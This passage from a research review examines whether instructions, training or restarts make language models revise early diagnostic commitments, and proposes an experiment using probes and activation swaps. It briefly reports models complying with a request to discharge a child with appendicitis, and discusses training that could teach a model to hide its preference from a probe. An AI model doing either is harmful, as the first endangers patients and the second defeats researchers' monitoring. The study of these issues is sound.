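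The general prompt was the only one that helped every model. With it, GPT-4o regained 4.8 of the 8.5 points it had lost because of the patient's bias, and GPT-3.5 Turbo regained less than 5 of the 39 it had lost. Instructing the models to separate facts from opinions made four of the six worse. A patient can mislead a doctor with true statements by choosing which symptoms to emphasize, so sorting facts from opinions may not remove the bias.

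Zuo and colleagues report results for the three prompts only with biased patients, so the general prompt may have improved the models' diagnoses without weakening the patient's influence. The models also gave their final answer as a single letter with no explanation, so a prompt to think broadly may have helped them more than it would help a reasoning model.

### Permission not to answer

Handler and colleagues found a larger effect when they instructed models about when to answer. Their five models could already abstain from medical multiple-choice questions. The added safety prompt required them to abstain unless they were highly confident in one option, because "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." When the correct option was missing, the share of questions the models answered anyway fell from about 70 to 48 percent.

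This result doesn't show that the models revised an early choice, because the safety prompt may only have raised how sure they had to be before answering. A model that gives its favorite option a 60 percent chance of being right might answer under the standard prompt and abstain under the safety prompt without changing its favorite or its estimate. In the lawyer's case, such a model might decline to give a diagnosis while still considering recurrent prostate cancer the most likely one. Because the correct option was missing, the models also had no right answer to switch to.

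A stricter standard for answering can also reduce correct answers. Grok 3 had the largest improvement, from 75 to 29 percent on one set of questions and from 73 to 34 percent on the other, but it became less accurate on questions that did have a correct option. Handler and colleagues plot this drop but don't give its size. The other four models' accuracy on those questions fell by only 1.0 point on average.

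For open-ended questions, the prompt instead told models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if they lacked information. On ordinary health questions, this reduced premature answers by only 4 to 8 points. In one adversarial test, a user described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. In those cases, reconsidering the diagnosis would not have helped, because the models already had it right and needed to refuse the request.

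### Looking for a second diagnosis

Sometimes the first diagnosis is right but incomplete. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had six models interview simulated patients with one to four conditions, and told the models not to stop at one diagnosis. None named the exact set of conditions in more than 10 percent of cases. The models often added wrong diagnoses as well as missing right ones.

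In a controlled test, GPT-5.6 questioned patients who each had two equally severe conditions. Each consultation ran twice, opening with a symptom of a different condition each time. GPT-5.6 found the condition that opened the consultation about twice as often as the other one. Since each condition came first in one of the runs, the gap can't come from one being easier to recognize. The opening symptom also influenced which questions the model asked, so the model may have missed the other condition partly because it never collected the evidence.

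Forcing GPT-5.6 to continue to twenty questions didn't solve the problem. By then it had found an average of 1.3 conditions when the patient had two, and 1.9 when the patient had four. The additional questions mostly led it to add wrong diagnoses. Models usually failed to name the exact set of conditions even with the full patient record, so missing information was not the only difficulty. A simple statistical classifier could recover most sets from the same records.

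A relevant finding helped more than extra questions. GPT-5.6 found the second condition 51 percent of the time when the opening included two symptoms that both conditions could cause, compared with 37 percent when only the first condition could cause the two symptoms. It named both conditions in 32 percent of cases with shared symptoms and 27 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

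Kesmen and colleagues did not run the models without the instruction to keep looking, so the instruction may have helped somewhat. Their task also differs from the lawyer's case, in which the model has to abandon its first idea, prostate cancer. In their task, the model has to keep a correct diagnosis and add another.

Jhang tried a similar request on newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Models gave five numerical estimates with a weight for each, and Jhang took the weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol put the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives trucks and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2 percent. In a separate run, its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent, so the alternatives all stayed near its single estimate.

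That is only an illustration, but the format did not reliably reduce bias in the full experiment either. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 showed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was an increase in error. In a later test, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Using the weights to average the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 point, so the request itself seems to have changed the numbers the models produced.

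### Does specific help work better, as it did with doctors?

In medicine, checklists of possible diseases tended to help more than general questions about thinking. With biased patients, the most general of the three prompts worked best, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the checklist finding. The other two prompts gave specific instructions about how to think but had no medical content. None of the three resembled a list of diseases or a question such as "What would explain the blood vessels on his chest?"

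The shared symptoms in *CLIMB* are the closest thing to specific medical help. They brought the second condition to the model's attention, much as a good checklist might for a doctor. But they were part of the patient's case, so the result shows the effect of evidence rather than instructions. The warning to the AI judges named the specific information to ignore, and it worked on one task but not the other.

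Models may also differ from students. If doctors make mistakes mainly because they lack knowledge, as one side of the clinical dispute holds, a model that has the knowledge might need only a general reminder to use it. But in the chemistry trial, the general instruction to consider alternatives did not improve accuracy. The two experiments differ in the task, the models and whether the models wrote out their reasoning, so we can't tell from them whether general reminders work. No study described here tested both a general prompt and one that supplied relevant content on the same cases.

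### Confidence can protect a wrong answer

A low anchoring score does not necessarily mean that a model's answers are accurate. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which resistance to an anchor depended on how strongly a model favored its answer, whether or not the answer was right. Confident models could resist the anchor even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

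A model that is firmly committed to prostate cancer might ignore a misleading number and also ignore the findings that point to cirrhosis. An anchoring test would count the first as a success and would not measure the second. An instruction to consider alternatives might make the model less sure of prostate cancer and more open to cirrhosis, but also easier to mislead with an irrelevant detail.

The same paper mentions a study in which Huang and colleagues swapped activations between runs and traced some effects of anchoring to relatively early layers of a model. An anchor can therefore start to affect the computation for a token well before the model produces any output. An instruction to reconsider may have to undo an influence already present at the first word of reasoning.

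## Can training or a restart do what an instruction does not?

Training changes a model's answers more than a sentence in the prompt does, but most of the gain so far has come from better first answers rather than better correction of wrong ones. Restarting helps when the model took a bad first step by chance, but if a detail in the case pushes the model toward the wrong answer, a new attempt will usually reach the same one.

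### What training to reflect has achieved

Reasoning models write "wait" and check their work without any instruction, because their training rewarded such traces or gave them such traces to imitate. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this checking. They collected 3,427 traces on mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to mark every line that gave a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

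In over 90 percent of reflections, the answer stayed the same. In most cases, less than 2 percent of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. These figures understate how useful reflection was, because most first answers were already right and a trace that gives the same answer six times counts as five reflections without a change. Qwen3-8B's first answer was right 81.2 percent of the time and its last answer 84.7 percent, so reflection cut its errors by a net 19 percent. Across the eight models, reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and took up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens.

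Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate traces from Qwen3-8B. They built training sets with equal numbers of tokens, but cut the traces in each set at a different candidate answer, from the first to the sixth. Training on the longest traces made the models 4.05 points more accurate than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3, although the models wrote thousands of extra tokens of reflection per problem.

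The traces in this experiment mostly repeated a right answer, so they trained the models more to check answers than to correct them. In a further experiment, the researchers took about 6,000 problems that each had one trace correcting a wrong answer and another only confirming a right answer. They varied the share of correcting traces in the training set from zero to 100 percent. After a wrong answer, the next answer was right 5.0 to 5.9 percent of the time for Llama and 3.6 to 4.6 percent for Qwen, with no upward trend as the share of correcting traces rose. Qwen's rate was lowest when every training trace contained a correction.

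Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for traces that reach the right answer, gave a similar result. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it improved first answers by 7.7 points and added 0.1 points through reflection. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

However, a first written answer comes too late to count as an early commitment, since Qwen3-8B wrote 7,918 tokens on average before giving one. Training may have improved the model's initial leaning, or it may have taught the model to reject more bad ideas before its first answer. Kang and colleagues examined only the text, so their results fit either explanation.

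### How training data sets the habit

A worked solution usually shows which route succeeded but not why the writer chose it. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that a model trained on such solutions learns to commit to one route at a fork in the reasoning without a good basis for choosing it.

One experiment used models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and chains of equations such as n = 10, m = n + 12 and l = n + 19. Two chains started from the same variable and only one led to the target, so the models had to choose between them at the first step. Training on correct solutions made the models very confident in their first step, whether it was right or wrong. Reordering the equations, which doesn't change the problem, could change the choice. Single attempts became more accurate as training went on, but the chance that at least one of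 many attempts would succeed eventually fell.

Adding one line to each training solution prevented this decline. The line listed the variables on which the target depended, then named the branch to follow. With it, the smaller model solved 93 percent of problems in one attempt and nearly all of them within 32 attempts. To write the line, the model has to trace the chain back from the target, so it searches before it commits. A medical equivalent would be to train a model on cases that compare the decisive findings before naming any diagnosis, though medical evidence is rarely as conclusive as an equation.

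The variety of the training data also mattered. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, with half the solutions in words and half in computer code. Models that saw only one kind of solution for each problem became increasingly fixed on one kind for any given problem, while models that saw both kinds for each problem continued to use both. Training a model to hold several diagnoses open may therefore require several lines of reasoning about the same patient, not just a wide variety of patients. The researchers measured accuracy and the choice of method, but did not look for an early commitment in the activations.

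In small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the first word of the trace strongly affected the reasoning. "Okay" led to long traces with many second thoughts, and "To" led to short, direct ones. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 116. When the researchers made it start with "Okay", it worked out the sum in two ways and reached the right answer, 146. But starting with "Okay" could also lead to a wrong answer on an easy question. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that began with "The" correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece. When it began with "Okay", it wrote several paragraphs of doubts and settled on Thessaloniki.

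These models had learned both habits, and a single word could switch them from one to the other. The chemistry model learned a single-pass style from the traces it was trained to imitate, so an instruction may have had much less of the other habit left to bring out.

### Training on objections to the model's own answers

In *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, Parab (2026) trains a model to question its own solutions. The model first solves a mathematics problem. It then receives its solution, labeled as another model's work, with a request to find the earliest step that might be wrong and ask what would change if it were. Next, it writes a new solution that responds to this question. It can repeat the questioning up to three times per problem. Each solution S earns a reward of

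R(S) = R_correct + 0.7 R_repair − 0.2 R_drift.

R_correct is 1 if the answer is right. R_repair is 1 if a new solution is right and the original was wrong. R_drift penalizes solutions that change the problem or fail to give a proper answer.

Suppose the original solution is wrong and the model writes two new ones, one right and one wrong. The three rewards are 0, 1.7 and 0, and their average is 0.57. Training makes the right solution more likely, because its reward is above average, and the other two less likely. Training also discourages harmful changes, because if the original was right and an objection led the model to a wrong answer, the new solution gets a reward of 0 and becomes less likely.

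The measured gains are small. On grade-school word problems, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model improved from about 33 to 36 percent with two questions per problem, and by 0.9 points with three. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model each gained 0.18 points. The paper's abstract reports gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points over standard step-by-step prompting, but no gain averaged over repeated runs in its tables exceeds 2.7 points.

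It's also unclear how much the questions contributed. Parab describes the baseline in one place as a model without reinforcement learning and in another as a model with the same training but no questions. If the first description is correct, rewarding right answers might have produced the improvement without the questions. The method uses about four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and Parab does not test what the same computation would achieve if it were used to generate additional independent solutions.

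Parab reports that most of the gain remained when the model no longer received the questions. Kuhn and colleagues found no such carry-over in the residents they trained to reflect, although Parab tested the models on the same kind of problem used in their training. The gain Parab reports probably doesn't reflect a change in early commitments. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that when small Qwen models worked on the same set of word problems, fewer than 5 percent of their eventual right answers were available after the first written step. If Parab's models are similar, they had few early commitments to change.

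### Rewarding a change of answer

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, come closer to training against early commitment. During reinforcement learning, they cut each trace at six points, from the beginning to the end, and forced ten answers at each. With cₖ as the share of right answers at point k, they computed

score = 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆

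and subtracted a multiple of this score from the training signal for the trace. The researchers describe this as a penalty for committing early. The table applies the formula to four possible traces about the lawyer with cirrhosis and an old prostate cancer, taking the multiple as 1.

| Forced answers | Score | Effect on the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cirrhosis throughout | 0 | None |
| Prostate cancer throughout | 0 | None |
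| Prostate cancer in the first half, cirrhosis in the second | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Cirrhosis in the first half, prostate cancer in the second | +0.9 | −0.9 |

A trace that stays with the wrong diagnosis gets the same score as one that stays with the right diagnosis, although the ordinary reward for a right final answer still favors the second. The method mainly rewards traces that move from a wrong answer to the right one, which is the change an instruction to consider alternatives is supposed to produce.

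The method worked well on some tasks. On the harder version of a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the method reached 61.1 percent accuracy, compared with 19.1 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Three Qwen3 models gained 2.9 to 5.8 points on science questions. The large gain on the puzzle came partly from giving credit to failed traces that had passed through a right answer. When the researchers adjusted the signal only for traces that ended correctly, the gain was 24 points instead of 42. Even this version gives most correct traces a bonus, so a stronger reward for being right could explain some of the improvement.

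Gai and colleagues report that the average score on the harder puzzle fell from −0.018 to −0.298, and conclude that the model became less prematurely confident. But they trained the model on this score, which also falls when more traces end in the right answer. They did not test the activations with a probe.

The method also probably can't do much about a commitment that exists before the trace begins. The first forced answer depends only on the prompt, so apart from chance it is the same for every trace the model writes about a given question. Training therefore can't use it to favor one trace over another. Training might still change the initial answer indirectly, and reporting the forced answers at each point separately would show whether it did.

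The same training made a 7-billion-parameter model somewhat more likely to mention misleading hints in mathematics problems. On competition problems, 22.2 percent of its traces mentioned the hint, compared with 15.2 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. This makes the traces more useful to a reader but doesn't show that the hints had less influence.

### What if training penalized the probe's reading?

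A more direct approach would be to run a probe early in each trace and penalize the model whenever the probe predicts the final answer with high confidence. No one seems to have published an experiment that does this.

Even a perfect version of this penalty could prevent only some errors. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, and found that 33.8 percent of its wrong answers had become stable by the midpoint of its reasoning. If other models are similar, the penalty would not prevent about two-thirds of errors. Penalizing every confident reading would also discourage correct early answers, and most early answers to recall questions are correct. Training data usually includes the right answer, so the penalty could apply only when the predicted answer is wrong.

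The penalty would also be hard to apply before the model writes its first word, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several traces about the same question, and a probe at the end of the prompt gives the same reading for all of them. The researchers would instead have to adjust the model's weights directly to lower the probe's score.

But a direct adjustment may only hide the answer from the probe. A simple probe's confidence depends on a single number, **w** · **x**. Training can lower this number by making the model less committed to prostate cancer, or by storing the same leaning in a different direction that later layers can use but the probe can't detect. Both outcomes reduce the penalty equally, and the second may require a smaller change to the model.

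If that happened, the model would still favor prostate cancer, and researchers would have lost a way to detect it. They could check by training a new probe afterward and by making the model answer before it reasons, as long as the original training had used neither method. Retraining the probe repeatedly during training would make the preference harder to hide, but the model might still represent the preference in a form that no probe of that type can detect. When Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to keep reasoning despite distractions, its reasoning traces regained most of their length, but the model regained little of its lost accuracy. Training can likewise improve a probe's reading without improving the decision the probe was meant to measure.

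### Starting again

A user can also discard the trace and ask again. For the chemistry model, this worked better than challenging it. Taking the most common of several answers worked better still.

Voting works less well when most runs make the same error. Suppose a model answers prostate cancer in 80 percent of runs on the lawyer's case and cirrhosis, the correct diagnosis, in the rest. A vote among nine runs will then pick prostate cancer 98 percent of the time. If the model answered cirrhosis in 60 percent of runs, the same vote would be right 73 percent of the time. Voting strengthens whatever leaning the prompt produces, so it reduces random errors but makes errors caused by a strong anchor more frequent.

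Fresh attempts may do better if they start differently. Nguyen and colleagues began each attempt with one of the eight most likely first words, and compared this with making every word choice more random. Early in training, a 1-billion-parameter model using varied first words found the right answer at least once in eight attempts on 34 percent of problems, compared with 26 percent under the milder of two random settings. By the end of training, the advantage had nearly disappeared, at 48 versus 46 percent. A user would also need some way to recognize the right answer among the eight.

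Changing a model through training can sometimes achieve more than giving it more attempts. On the harder number puzzle in the experiment by Gai and colleagues, their model solved 61.1 percent of problems with one attempt at each, while the model with ordinary training solved 24.0 percent with 128. On difficult mathematics problems, the benefit was closer to that of doubling the number of attempts. Neither comparison accounts for the extra training.

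### Altering the case

If a detail of the case causes the error, a restart can remove or change that detail. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system built around this idea. One copy of a language model chooses which medical specialists should discuss the case, and another proposes three possible diagnoses. Further copies act as the specialists. Each picks out the findings that support a diagnosis, edits them and diagnoses the edited case. An edit can reverse, delete or replace a finding, change its severity, or add a new one.

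The system measures the effect of each edit as

gap = |P(d given the original case) − P(d′ given the edited case)|,

where d is the diagnosis before the edit and d′ the diagnosis after it. If deleting the lawyer's old cancer lowers the model's confidence in recurrent cancer from 0.9 to 0.4, the gap is 0.5. The measure has an odd property. If the model switches from 90 percent confidence in cancer to 90 percent confidence in cirrhosis, the gap is zero, although the edit has changed the diagnosis completely. You and colleagues use a separate score for changes of diagnosis when they select which edits to show the specialists.

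The specialists see the most informative edits and discuss the case until three-quarters of them agree. If they can't agree, a judge chooses one of the three original diagnoses, so the final answer will be wrong if the right diagnosis wasn't among them.

Unlike a general request to consider alternatives, this procedure tests what a diagnosis depends on. It doesn't show whether that dependence is reasonable. Norman's argument about the medical students implies that an old cancer should make recurrent cancer somewhat more likely, so confidence should fall somewhat when that detail is deleted.

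The system had the highest average accuracy across three sets of 80 to 100 cases for all seven models tested. Llama-3.1-8B gained 13.2 points over step-by-step reasoning, while a model specialized in medical reasoning gained 2.2. DeepSeek-R1 gained 4.1 points over the next best method. On one set of emergency cases, however, a small medical model was more accurate after seeing five worked examples (26.7 percent) than with the full system (22.5 percent).

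Removing the edits from the system lowered Llama's accuracy from 43.3 to 23.3 percent, a difference of six diagnoses in a test of only 30 cases. In the paper's main example, a simulated lung specialist first diagnoses a lung disease, then attributes the fluid in the patient's lungs to a brain hemorrhage. The researchers credit this change partly to a neurosurgeon and an independent clinician who pointed out the timing of the brain injury. The independent clinician makes no edits, so a fresh reading of the case may have contributed as much as the edits did.

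You et al. compared their system with a vote among three independent answers. The system uses several specialists, edits for each diagnosis and often more than one round of discussion, so it makes many more calls to the model. A vote with the same number of calls might have closed some of the gap. On cases with a strong misleading detail, the extra votes might instead have lowered accuracy, which would be a good reason to prefer the edits, but the paper does not report those cases separately.

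### Blocking a commitment before it spreads

An agent that researches a question on the web can build many later steps on an early conclusion. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gives such an agent a system that records which claims, plans and draft passages depend on which evidence. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, GPT-4o estimates, from 0 to 1, how far the conclusion would narrow the remaining hypotheses, how much contrary information it would discard and how hard it would be to undo. The system averages the three estimates and multiplies the average by 1 − T, where T is the estimated chance that later research would expose a mistake. It blocks the conclusion if the result exceeds 0.35.

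For example, estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.8. If T is 0.5, the risk is 0.40, so the system blocks the conclusion and the agent has to gather more evidence. If T is 0.7, the risk is 0.24, so the agent can accept the conclusion.

The system also withdraws conclusions it has already accepted. It does this when reliable contrary evidence arrives and support for the conclusion falls below a threshold. It then marks the plans and drafts that relied on the conclusion as out of date, but keeps findings that have independent support, which a restart from scratch would discard.

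Across two benchmarks and four models, the system raised the share of expected findings in the agents' reports by 3.6 percentage points, and a larger share of what they reported was correct. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7 to 13.1 percent. Most of the improvement came from blocking. On one benchmark, the agent reported 16.2 percent of the expected findings without the system, 17.8 percent with repair alone, 19.0 percent with blocking alone and 19.6 percent with both.

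The same experiments include something close to an instruction to consider alternatives. In one version, the model listed five competing answers to the research question, ranked them by plausibility and started from the highest-ranked one. Without any blocking or repair, this raised the share of expected findings from 16.2 to 17.5 percent and lowered the share of overturned conclusions from 31.7 to 24.0 percent. Considering alternatives before the research began helped a little, and adding the full system helped more.

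The count of overturned conclusions includes only those that the agent's own later research contradicted, so it misses mistakes the agent never discovered. For example, an agent that settled on prostate cancer and then stopped looking at the liver would have a count of zero.

Abaskohi and colleagues did not compare their system with repeated independent runs. The system added only 6.5 percent to the text the agent read and 4.2 percent to the text it wrote, which is less than a tenth of what another run would need. A more informative comparison would use those extra tokens for a plain reminder to look for contrary evidence.

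The system tracks only the conclusions an agent writes down, so it can't show whether the model had settled on one earlier. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) proposes a measure that could help. The measure compares an agent's activations at a given step across several runs of the same task, and treats high similarity as a sign that the agent has settled on an interpretation. Runs with the same prompt will have similar activations for other reasons too, so the measure would need a baseline from tasks on which the agent is known to be undecided. With that baseline, researchers could test whether blocking a written conclusion keeps the model open to alternatives or only delays when it writes one down.

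## What experiment would separate a changed decision from a longer justification?

To tell a changed decision from a longer justification, a researcher has to find out what the model would answer before it reasons, and compare the prompt to consider alternatives with other text of the same length. The nearest precedent is a test in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* that held an agent's earlier work fixed and varied what it read next. However, the instruction in that test told the agent to commit rather than reconsider.

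### The nearest precedent

The agent was Llama-3.1-70B, answering questions that often required facts from several documents. At each step it wrote a thought, took an action such as a search, and read the result. The three conditions shared the same history through the third step. The standard agent then continued with no added prompt. In the second condition, a prompt told the agent to commit to a specific strategy, state it and follow it through. In the third, a filler prompt with about the same number of tokens told the agent to continue as it normally would. The researchers ran 100 questions ten times in each condition.

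Variability is the standard deviation of the number of steps across the ten runs, divided by the average. Similarity measures how closely the activations of different runs align at the fourth step, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

| | Standard agent | Filler | Commitment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability in number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
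| Similarity of activations between runs | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.995 |

The commitment prompt reduced variability by 28 percent compared with the filler and by 15 percent compared with the standard agent, which had no added text. The 15 percent reduction was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More than half of the gap between the two prompts arose because the agent was more variable with the filler than the standard agent was, although that increase could be due to chance.

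Accuracy did not improve with the commitment prompt. The standard agent was already right 92 percent of the time, so there were few errors to correct. It consistently gave the same wrong answer to four questions, and the agent still got all four wrong with the prompt.

The filler was not entirely neutral either. It told the agent to take the time it needed, consider the information it had gathered and work at its own pace. In an experiment on reconsideration, this wording would be a mild version of the instruction being tested.

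The similar activations showed only that the runs had become stable. Ten runs that all settle on the same wrong diagnosis can resemble one another as closely as ten that all settle on the right one. Average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent nearly always got right and 0.932 for questions it nearly always got wrong in the same way, a difference that chance could explain.

Runs can also have similar activations just because they contain the same text. The filler raised similarity from 0.922 to 0.979, but the agent's behavior became no more consistent. In runs without an added prompt, the overlap in what the agent had read predicted its variability better than its activations did. Once the researchers accounted for that overlap, the activations predicted almost nothing.

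### A proposed design

No one has run the design that follows. It is a proposal, and it combines methods that researchers have already used separately.

Each case would have three versions, like the vignettes that Al Essa and colleagues gave their students: one without a misleading cue, one with the cue early and one with it late. Unlike a student, a model can diagnose all three versions under every prompt. The experiment should count errors that match the cue separately from other errors, as the student experiment did, because answering "prostate cancer" less often is no improvement if the model gives another wrong answer, such as "stomach cancer", instead.

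A first plain run of each case provides the reference answer. The researcher then runs the case again in five ways.

| Added to the prompt | Example | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Length-matched filler | "This case comes from a file in which every entry has the same layout." | Extra text |
| Review request | "Review the case before you answer." | A request to look again |
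| Generic instruction | "Consider at least two other diagnoses before you settle on one." | A request for alternatives |
| Content-specific instruction | "Consider what would explain the blood vessels on his chest." | A pointer to the decisive finding |

The experiment needs the second plain run because answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, and the filler because almost any change to a prompt alters some answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1 percent. In a separate test on triage decisions, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between identical runs, but 12 of those 14 did not clearly exceed the effect of a paraphrase, so a second plain run alone would not have shown that they were doubtful.

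The filler has to match the instruction in length because larger edits change more answers. On one triage question, paraphrasing 5 percent of the tokens changed 6 percent of the answers, and paraphrasing 60 percent changed 14 percent. The filler also can't contain an instruction, so it could be a remark about the layout of the case file, but not "take your time." The researcher would pad the shorter prompts to the same length and write several versions of each, so that the result doesn't depend on the wording of one sentence.

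The content-specific instruction should point to a finding without naming the diagnosis. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) tested scripted objections to a model's answers and found that naming a target answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 50 percentage points. Even pointing to a finding could act as a hint, so some runs should point to an irrelevant one, such as the lawyer's ulcer from two years ago. If the model then abandons cirrhosis, it is responding to the hint rather than the evidence.

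The instruction should go in the prompt, where it can affect the early state. One advantage of placing it after the case is that the activations for the case stay the same whatever text follows, because a language model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. But the instruction's position may also affect the results. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about answer format from the objection to the question, one model gave in to objections 19 points more often and another 8 points less often, on the same 36 questions. Some runs should therefore put the instruction before the case.

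### What to measure

Before the model writes anything, a probe reads its likely diagnosis from the activations at the end of the prompt. A copy of the run is forced to answer at the same point, and further copies are forced to answer at each tenth of the trace. The original run continues undisturbed to its final answer. Forced answers and probes have different weaknesses, so an early change is more convincing if both show it.

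The researcher also counts the reasoning tokens, because an instruction that doubles the length of a trace also doubles the length of each tenth. The researcher therefore needs to plot the forced answers against both the number of tokens and the share of the trace. To calculate correction and harm rates, the researcher compares the final answers in each arm with those of the first plain run.

Counting words such as "wait" would not be a good substitute, because the word mostly shows what a model learned from. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced it through the training of many open models. The word stayed almost absent in 17 of 18 models that started without it and then learned by reinforcement learning alone, although accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 43 points. Of 14 models that also started without it but learned from reasoning traces, 13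 picked it up. Kou and colleagues also warn against using another language model to judge how often a trace revises itself, because its judgments can show the opposite trend from the one human readers find.

Each arm needs repeated runs of the same case. Gupta and colleagues took 20 samples per question because a model that gives in 20 percent of the time appears never to give in if the researcher looks only at its most likely answer. Looking only at that answer would also hide the effect of an instruction that made "prostate cancer" less frequent but left it the most common answer.

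### What each result predicts

The four possible effects of an instruction produce different patterns in these measurements. The table compares the instruction with the filler on cases where the cue usually misleads the model.

| What the instruction does | Answer before reasoning | Forced answers during the trace | Final answers | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the early commitment | Right more often | Stay with the new answer | More corrections than harm | May not change |
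| Leads the model to overturn it later | Same | Switch partway and stay switched | More corrections than harm | Usually more |
| Only lengthens the justification | Same | Same | Same | More |
| Causes unjustified changes | Usually the same | Switch without a new finding from the case | Harm rises, including on cases without the cue | More or fewer |

An instruction might change the early commitment in easy cases and only lengthen the trace in hard ones, so the researcher should classify individual cases before averaging them. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), an audit of question answering with retrieved documents, offers a strict rule for this. It counts a change as stable only if two runs under one condition agree, two runs under the other agree, and the two pairs give different answers. The rule will miss real shifts in the probability of an answer, but a case that passes it is unlikely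 to be noise.

The version without the cue also shows whether the instruction weakened the anchor or just made the model better at diagnosis. Suppose that with the filler, the model is right on 80 percent of cases without the cue and 50 percent with it, so the cue lowers accuracy by 30 points. With the instruction, the figures are 85 and 60 percent, so the cue lowers accuracy by 25 points. Accuracy on the misleading version has risen by 10 points, but only 5 of those come from weakening the anchor, and the other 5 come from better diagnosis in general.

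The early and late versions test whether the order of the findings matters. If the instruction narrows the gap between their results, the model depends less on which finding it read first.

### Checking that the probe reads the decision

An instruction changes a model's activations just by being in the prompt. A probe trained on plain prompts might therefore give prostate cancer a lower score when the instruction is present, even if the model leans toward that diagnosis just as strongly. Mendi and Bent had this kind of problem. Their probe trained on shortened conversations did little better than chance on full ones, although a probe trained on full conversations worked.

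The remedy is to train a separate probe in each arm and test it in all the others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested probes for a hidden concept this way to see whether they still worked under other prompts and training methods. If the probes transfer well between the filler and instruction arms, a difference in their readings is more likely to reflect the model's leaning. If they don't, the researcher has to rely on forced answers.

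A probe might also detect the cue instead of the decision. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), models read a hint that favored one option, and a probe at the end of the reasoning identified that option with over 86 percent accuracy. Accuracy stayed high even when the model did not follow the hint. In the lawyer's case, a probe could find "prostate cancer" in the activations of a model that is about to answer cirrhosis.

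Two comparisons would help rule this out. The first is with a text-only baseline like the one Mendi and Bent used, which the probe has to beat. The second scores the probe only on cases that contain the cue, so it can succeed only by distinguishing runs that end in cancer from runs that end in cirrhosis.

During the trace, the probe also needs a control for the diagnosis the model is about to write, such as the second probe that Han and colleagues trained at the same positions. This control matters more with the instruction to consider alternatives, which adds names of diagnoses to the trace. If a probe finds nothing, the researcher should repeat the same study's planted-signal check to make sure the probe wasn't just badly trained before treating the result as evidence that the model was undecided.

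### Testing whether the early state matters

To isolate the early state, the researcher would steer the model only at the end of the prompt and stop steering before the first reasoning token. Esakkiraja and colleagues and Cox and colleagues instead steered throughout the response. Each steered run would be paired with an unsteered run on the same case, as in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), which also counted the right answers that steering made wrong.

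Swapping activations between arms would test the instruction itself. The researcher copies the activations at the end of the prompt from a run with the instruction into a run with the filler, then lets the model continue. If the model now answers cirrhosis more often, the effect must have come through the copied activations, because the second run's prompt doesn't contain the instruction. In the reverse swap, the researcher copies the activations from a run with the filler into a run with the instruction. If the instruction still works, it probably acts later, while the model reasons with the instruction in its context.

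The copied state might encode the request to consider alternatives rather than a new preferred answer. The model would then start listing alternatives in a run whose prompt didn't request them. Forcing an answer immediately after the swap can help distinguish these two possibilities. If that answer is still prostate cancer, and the model reaches cirrhosis only after a page of reasoning, the swap has transferred the instruction without changing the early commitment. A swap that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have copied the wrong layer or too few tokens.

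### A worked example

All the results in this example are hypothetical. A researcher compares each run's final answer with the answer from the first plain run on the same case. The answers differ on 12 percent of cases in the second plain run, 13 percent with the filler and 18 percent with the generic instruction.

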